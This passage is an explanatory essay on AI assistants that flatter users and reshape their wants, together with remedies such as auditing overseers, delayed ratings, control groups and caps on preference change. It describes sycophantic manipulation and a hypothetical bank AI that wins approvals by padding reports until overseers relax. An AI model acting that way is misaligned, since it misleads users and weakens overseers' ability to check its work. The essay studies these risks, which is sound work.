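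This finding is some of the best evidence that flattery can change what people expect from others. The difference was small, and the researchers had planned this measure as exploratory. But their assistants kept no memory between conversations, and one that did might have a larger effect. For now, people still seem to have friends who can disagree with the assistant, if they tell those friends what it said.

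### The cost and strength of persuasion

The expense that makes so much advertising unprofitable hardly restrains an AI assistant. A mustard maker pays for every commercial, including those that reach people who hate mustard. An assistant's user starts the conversation, may pay for it, and explains what is worrying them. Adding a sentence that nudges the user one way or the other costs almost nothing, and the user's reply shows how they took it.

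Persuasion that is easy to produce can still be weak. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot favored whatever people were already leaning toward, but it made them less attached to it. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot. They had surveyed 249 researchers beforehand, and 82 percent predicted the opposite. Even the more flattering chatbot didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot, probably because it also gave them useful information, which outweighed the flattery.

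That result is reassuring about individual decisions, most of which weren't the kind people agonize over for months. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that developers have spent months optimizing to change its users in some way. The experiment also shows that a short conversation can affect what people do, though here the effect was mostly good.

### Leaving and suing

Some people do cut back on using AI after noticing that it flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who tried to customize the flattery away. Some of them felt that this made the model less intelligent, and they stopped using AI for emotional matters.

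But the users who leave are the ones who notice what is happening and mind it. The next ratings come from those who stay, so average satisfaction may rise, as it did when the language app drove away its serious learners. Someone whose wants have changed to fit the assistant has no reason to leave or to warn anyone.

Courts have a similar weakness, because a lawsuit usually begins with someone who believes that a product harmed them. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case could also point to design features that millions of people used, whereas an assistant might flatter only a few users, because of training that nobody meant to have this effect.

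In some ways, suing an AI developer may be easier than suing a tobacco company. The developer may have a record of every word its assistant wrote, while nobody recorded how each cigarette affected a smoker. Section 230 may also be a weaker defense for developers, because an assistant writes its own answers. But 43 years passed between the Brown & Williamson memo about selling nicotine and Judge Kessler's ruling, and developers replace their models far more often. Courts will probably do more about severe injuries than about gradual changes that users welcome.

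### When the overseer is the customer

Many proposals for safe AI rely on systems that invite correction from a human overseer, who checks the AI's work, sends back what is wrong and can shut the system down. If developers reward the AI when the overseer approves, the overseer becomes its customer, and a customer who asks for less is easier to satisfy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) connects this to Russell's argument about clicks. A system that earns its reward through an overseer's behavior may have an incentive to influence that behavior, just as a recommender may have an incentive to influence its users' opinions.

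Suppose an AI writes 100 programs a month for a bank, and the overseer sends back 20, mostly because the AI hasn't tested them properly. The AI could raise its approvals from 80 to 95 by testing more. It could also get to 95 by attaching a 40-page test report with a cheerful summary to every program until the overseer stops reading the reports, though the programs would be as bad as before. In both cases, the AI accepts every correction and asks whether there are any more.

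An AI that developers train on one program at a time may never discover this strategy. But if the bank chooses between versions of the AI by their approval rates after overseers have worked with them for months, it may pick one that has made its overseers lenient, just as the canteens' head office picked the salty soup. The bank can't forbid overseers to relax, because they should spend less time checking an AI whose work really has improved.

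The bank can protect its overseers from this much better than anyone can protect ordinary customers. Under consumer sovereignty, customers are the final judges of what they want, but an overseer's job is to apply the bank's standards, so the bank can find out when an approval is mistaken. It can train overseers to recognize padding and flattery. It can also slip in 20 programs with known faults every month. If the overseer catches 18 of them in January and nine in June, a rising approval rate over those months is a bad sign. The bank can also check whether approved programs crash, and replace overseers before they become complacent.

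This reply is strong for work whose results show up quickly. It is weaker when an AI recommends a pension policy or plans a ten-year research program, because nobody may know for years whether the overseer should have approved. People's judgment is hardest to replace in such cases, so developers may have to rely more heavily on approval there, even though it is harder to check.

Rotation also has to bring in people the AI hasn't influenced. Krueger and colleagues found that moving recommenders between groups of users didn't work well in their news simulation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) explain that such swaps only weaken the incentive, partly because the systems return to the same environments. If all the bank's overseers work with copies of the same AI, a replacement may be as lenient as the person they replace.

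### Scoring by the wants people started with

Everitt and colleagues develop the proposal to score a recommender on the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions doesn't raise its score. A food company does something similar when it tests a recipe on people who have never eaten it.

The recommender may still influence the prediction. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that companies commonly build such models from past clicks. A recommender that changes how people react to what they see can therefore change the predictions, and with them its score. Carey and colleagues add that removing one incentive may not help if another leads to the same behavior. For example, a recommender that gains nothing from making people angry might still show them angry posts if it gains from keeping them up late and those posts do that too.

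People can also change when the system has no incentive to change them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path is worth 1, but a person is standing in the short path. An ordinary optimizer pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers' method makes the robot plan as if it couldn't move the person, so it takes the long path. But if it knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path.

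The researchers then applied their method to the news simulation. It slowed but didn't stop the change in users' interests, without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if wants are stable enough to withstand unintended influence. People's taste for salt doesn't seem to be that stable.

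### Limiting how far wants may move

Another approach is to limit how much people's wants change, whatever the cause. A cap on the nicotine in cigarettes is a rough market counterpart, since it limits how much craving each cigarette can produce. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose comparing people's wants with what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and limiting both the total difference and the difference at any one time.

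Suppose someone's interest in politics would stay at 40 on a 100-point scale without an assistant. The rules might allow a gap from that level of at most 2 points in any week, and weekly gaps that add up to at most 60 over a year. A 1-point gap that lasts all year uses up 52 of the 60, while a 2-point gap that disappears after a week uses up only 2. The yearly limit is therefore much stricter about lasting changes than brief ones. Kanwal and Tran intend the weekly limit to control speed, but as written it allows a sudden jump to 42 as well as a slow drift there. To limit speed, they would have to compare each week's gap with the previous week's.

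Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave open the baseline, the limits and the way to measure distance. A tutoring system that never changed what its pupils cared about would be a poor tutor, so they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. But under the limits, a new love of chemistry would still count the same as a new love of gambling if both were equally far from the baseline.

Another proposal is that a system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that people's wants depend on. This seems more promising against flattery, because researchers can often check a belief without deciding which wants are good. It wouldn't help with someone who knows all the facts about gambling and has come to love it.

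### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose asking users what they want. Film ratings already warn people about a film before they see it, and a recommender could similarly display a warning about how a series of videos is likely to affect someone's tastes and let them decline. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who watched three musicals with a visiting aunt could then say they don't want any more.

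Ashton and Franklin cite work suggesting that people's wishes about their own wants are more stable than ordinary wants. Those wishes should therefore be harder for a system to change before it asks about them, but Ashton and Franklin don't know how much harder. The system would also have to predict its effect on each person, which nobody can yet do well. The wording of the question also affects the answer. More people would probably accept help "discovering new music" than agree to let a company change their taste in music, even if the songs were the same.

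### Later ratings and untouched groups

Shops let people return a coat after they have worn it around the house, and developers could similarly ask for ratings a week or a month after a conversation. Later ratings would help capture the regret of Claude users who liked romantic messages at first but wished they hadn't sent them.

Delayed ratings help against exploitation because people have time to regret what they did, but the assistant also has longer to change what they want, which can increase its reward for doing so. The restaurant owner, for example, would probably rate the flattering adviser higher after two years than after two weeks. Developers could reduce this problem by also asking people who have never used the assistant to judge the same advice.

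Developers could also withhold the assistant from a group of people, as Facebook has withheld advertisements from a small share of its users since 2013. Such a group was useful in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Comparing only their two chatbots would have shown that more flattery left people more attached to their first inclinations, but not that people in either group ended up no further apart than people without a chatbot.

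Comparison groups without access to an AI assistant are harder to maintain for years, because their members would have to give up a useful product and would still pick up ideas from friends who use it. A difference between the groups could show whether the assistant is changing people at all, which a rise in satisfaction can't, but it wouldn't show which group is better off.

### Limits from users and regulators

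In the 2020 social media experiment, most people who could set daily limits for themselves did so. People can also try to train an algorithm by refusing what it offers. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models users who decide sensibly whether to start something but impulsively how long to continue, and works out how much patience they need to train an algorithm this way.

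Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music for work but is easily distracted by a favorite singer. If the singer's songs keep this person listening for 40 minutes and calm music for 20, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will keep playing the singer unless the person refuses those songs more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up music they would have enjoyed somewhat, so only people who look far enough ahead will bother. Shirali finds that even a small extra effort, such as clicking a button that has no other benefit, can make it much easier to signal displeasure, because people can do so without leaving.

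These tools help people resist a temptation they recognize. They do little for someone who is glad to want more praise, and that person might use the same button to ask for it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose among assistants, more than half chose the agreeable one.

Regulators can set limits that don't depend on what users choose, as the settlement with Meta does for teenagers. They can easily check whether an app has autoplay. Flattery is harder to regulate because it is spread across millions of answers and isn't a separate feature that can be turned off. A rule could instead restrict how much developers reward approval, or require tests like Conlon and Schwardmann's, which count the arguments on each side. But the chatbot that manipulated only 2 percent of its simulated users would do well on many such tests. Developers might also end up with assistants that give balanced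 arguments but flatter people in ways the tests don't count.

### Which of a person's wants should count

In a 2024 paper on changing wants, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a better standard could solve the problem. They assumed that an AI has exact information about what a person wants and how those wants will change, and compared eight ways to judge its actions.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
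|---|---|
| Wants at each moment | It may pay to create wants that give higher scores |
| Wants at the end | Earlier objections to the change don't count |
| Wants at the start | The person may be stuck with wants they would have outgrown |
| Wants the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help them develop better ones |
| Wants at each moment, if they develop as they would have without the AI | This rules out even welcome influence |
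| Wants at the next step only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still work |
| One set of wants chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of wants the person might have, compared with doing nothing | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

They illustrate the difficulty with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. If the assistant follows her original wants, it will refuse, even if she has good reasons for changing her mind. If it follows her final wants, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health so that she is satisfied with the food.

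Judging an assistant by the wants a user would have had without it avoids directly rewarding the assistant for changing the user, but this standard can still lead to harm. For example, Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet without the assistant, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that follows this standard will still push him into that life.

The last and most cautious standard in the table allows an action only if the person would be at least as well off as without the AI, judged by every set of wants they might come to have. In the example where an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his original wants count against showing him any conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing. That seems right, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome. If the AI instead offers piano lessons, which Bob would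 dislike at first and later love, the standard forbids those too.

A rule based only on how strongly Bob wants things, and how those wants change, must either allow both the piano lessons and the conspiracy theories or forbid both. To tell them apart, someone has to judge that music is a better thing to come to love, or that one method of changing Bob is more acceptable than the other.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem. They also suggest that developers should consider whether to build an AI at all if nothing it could do would pass the most cautious test.
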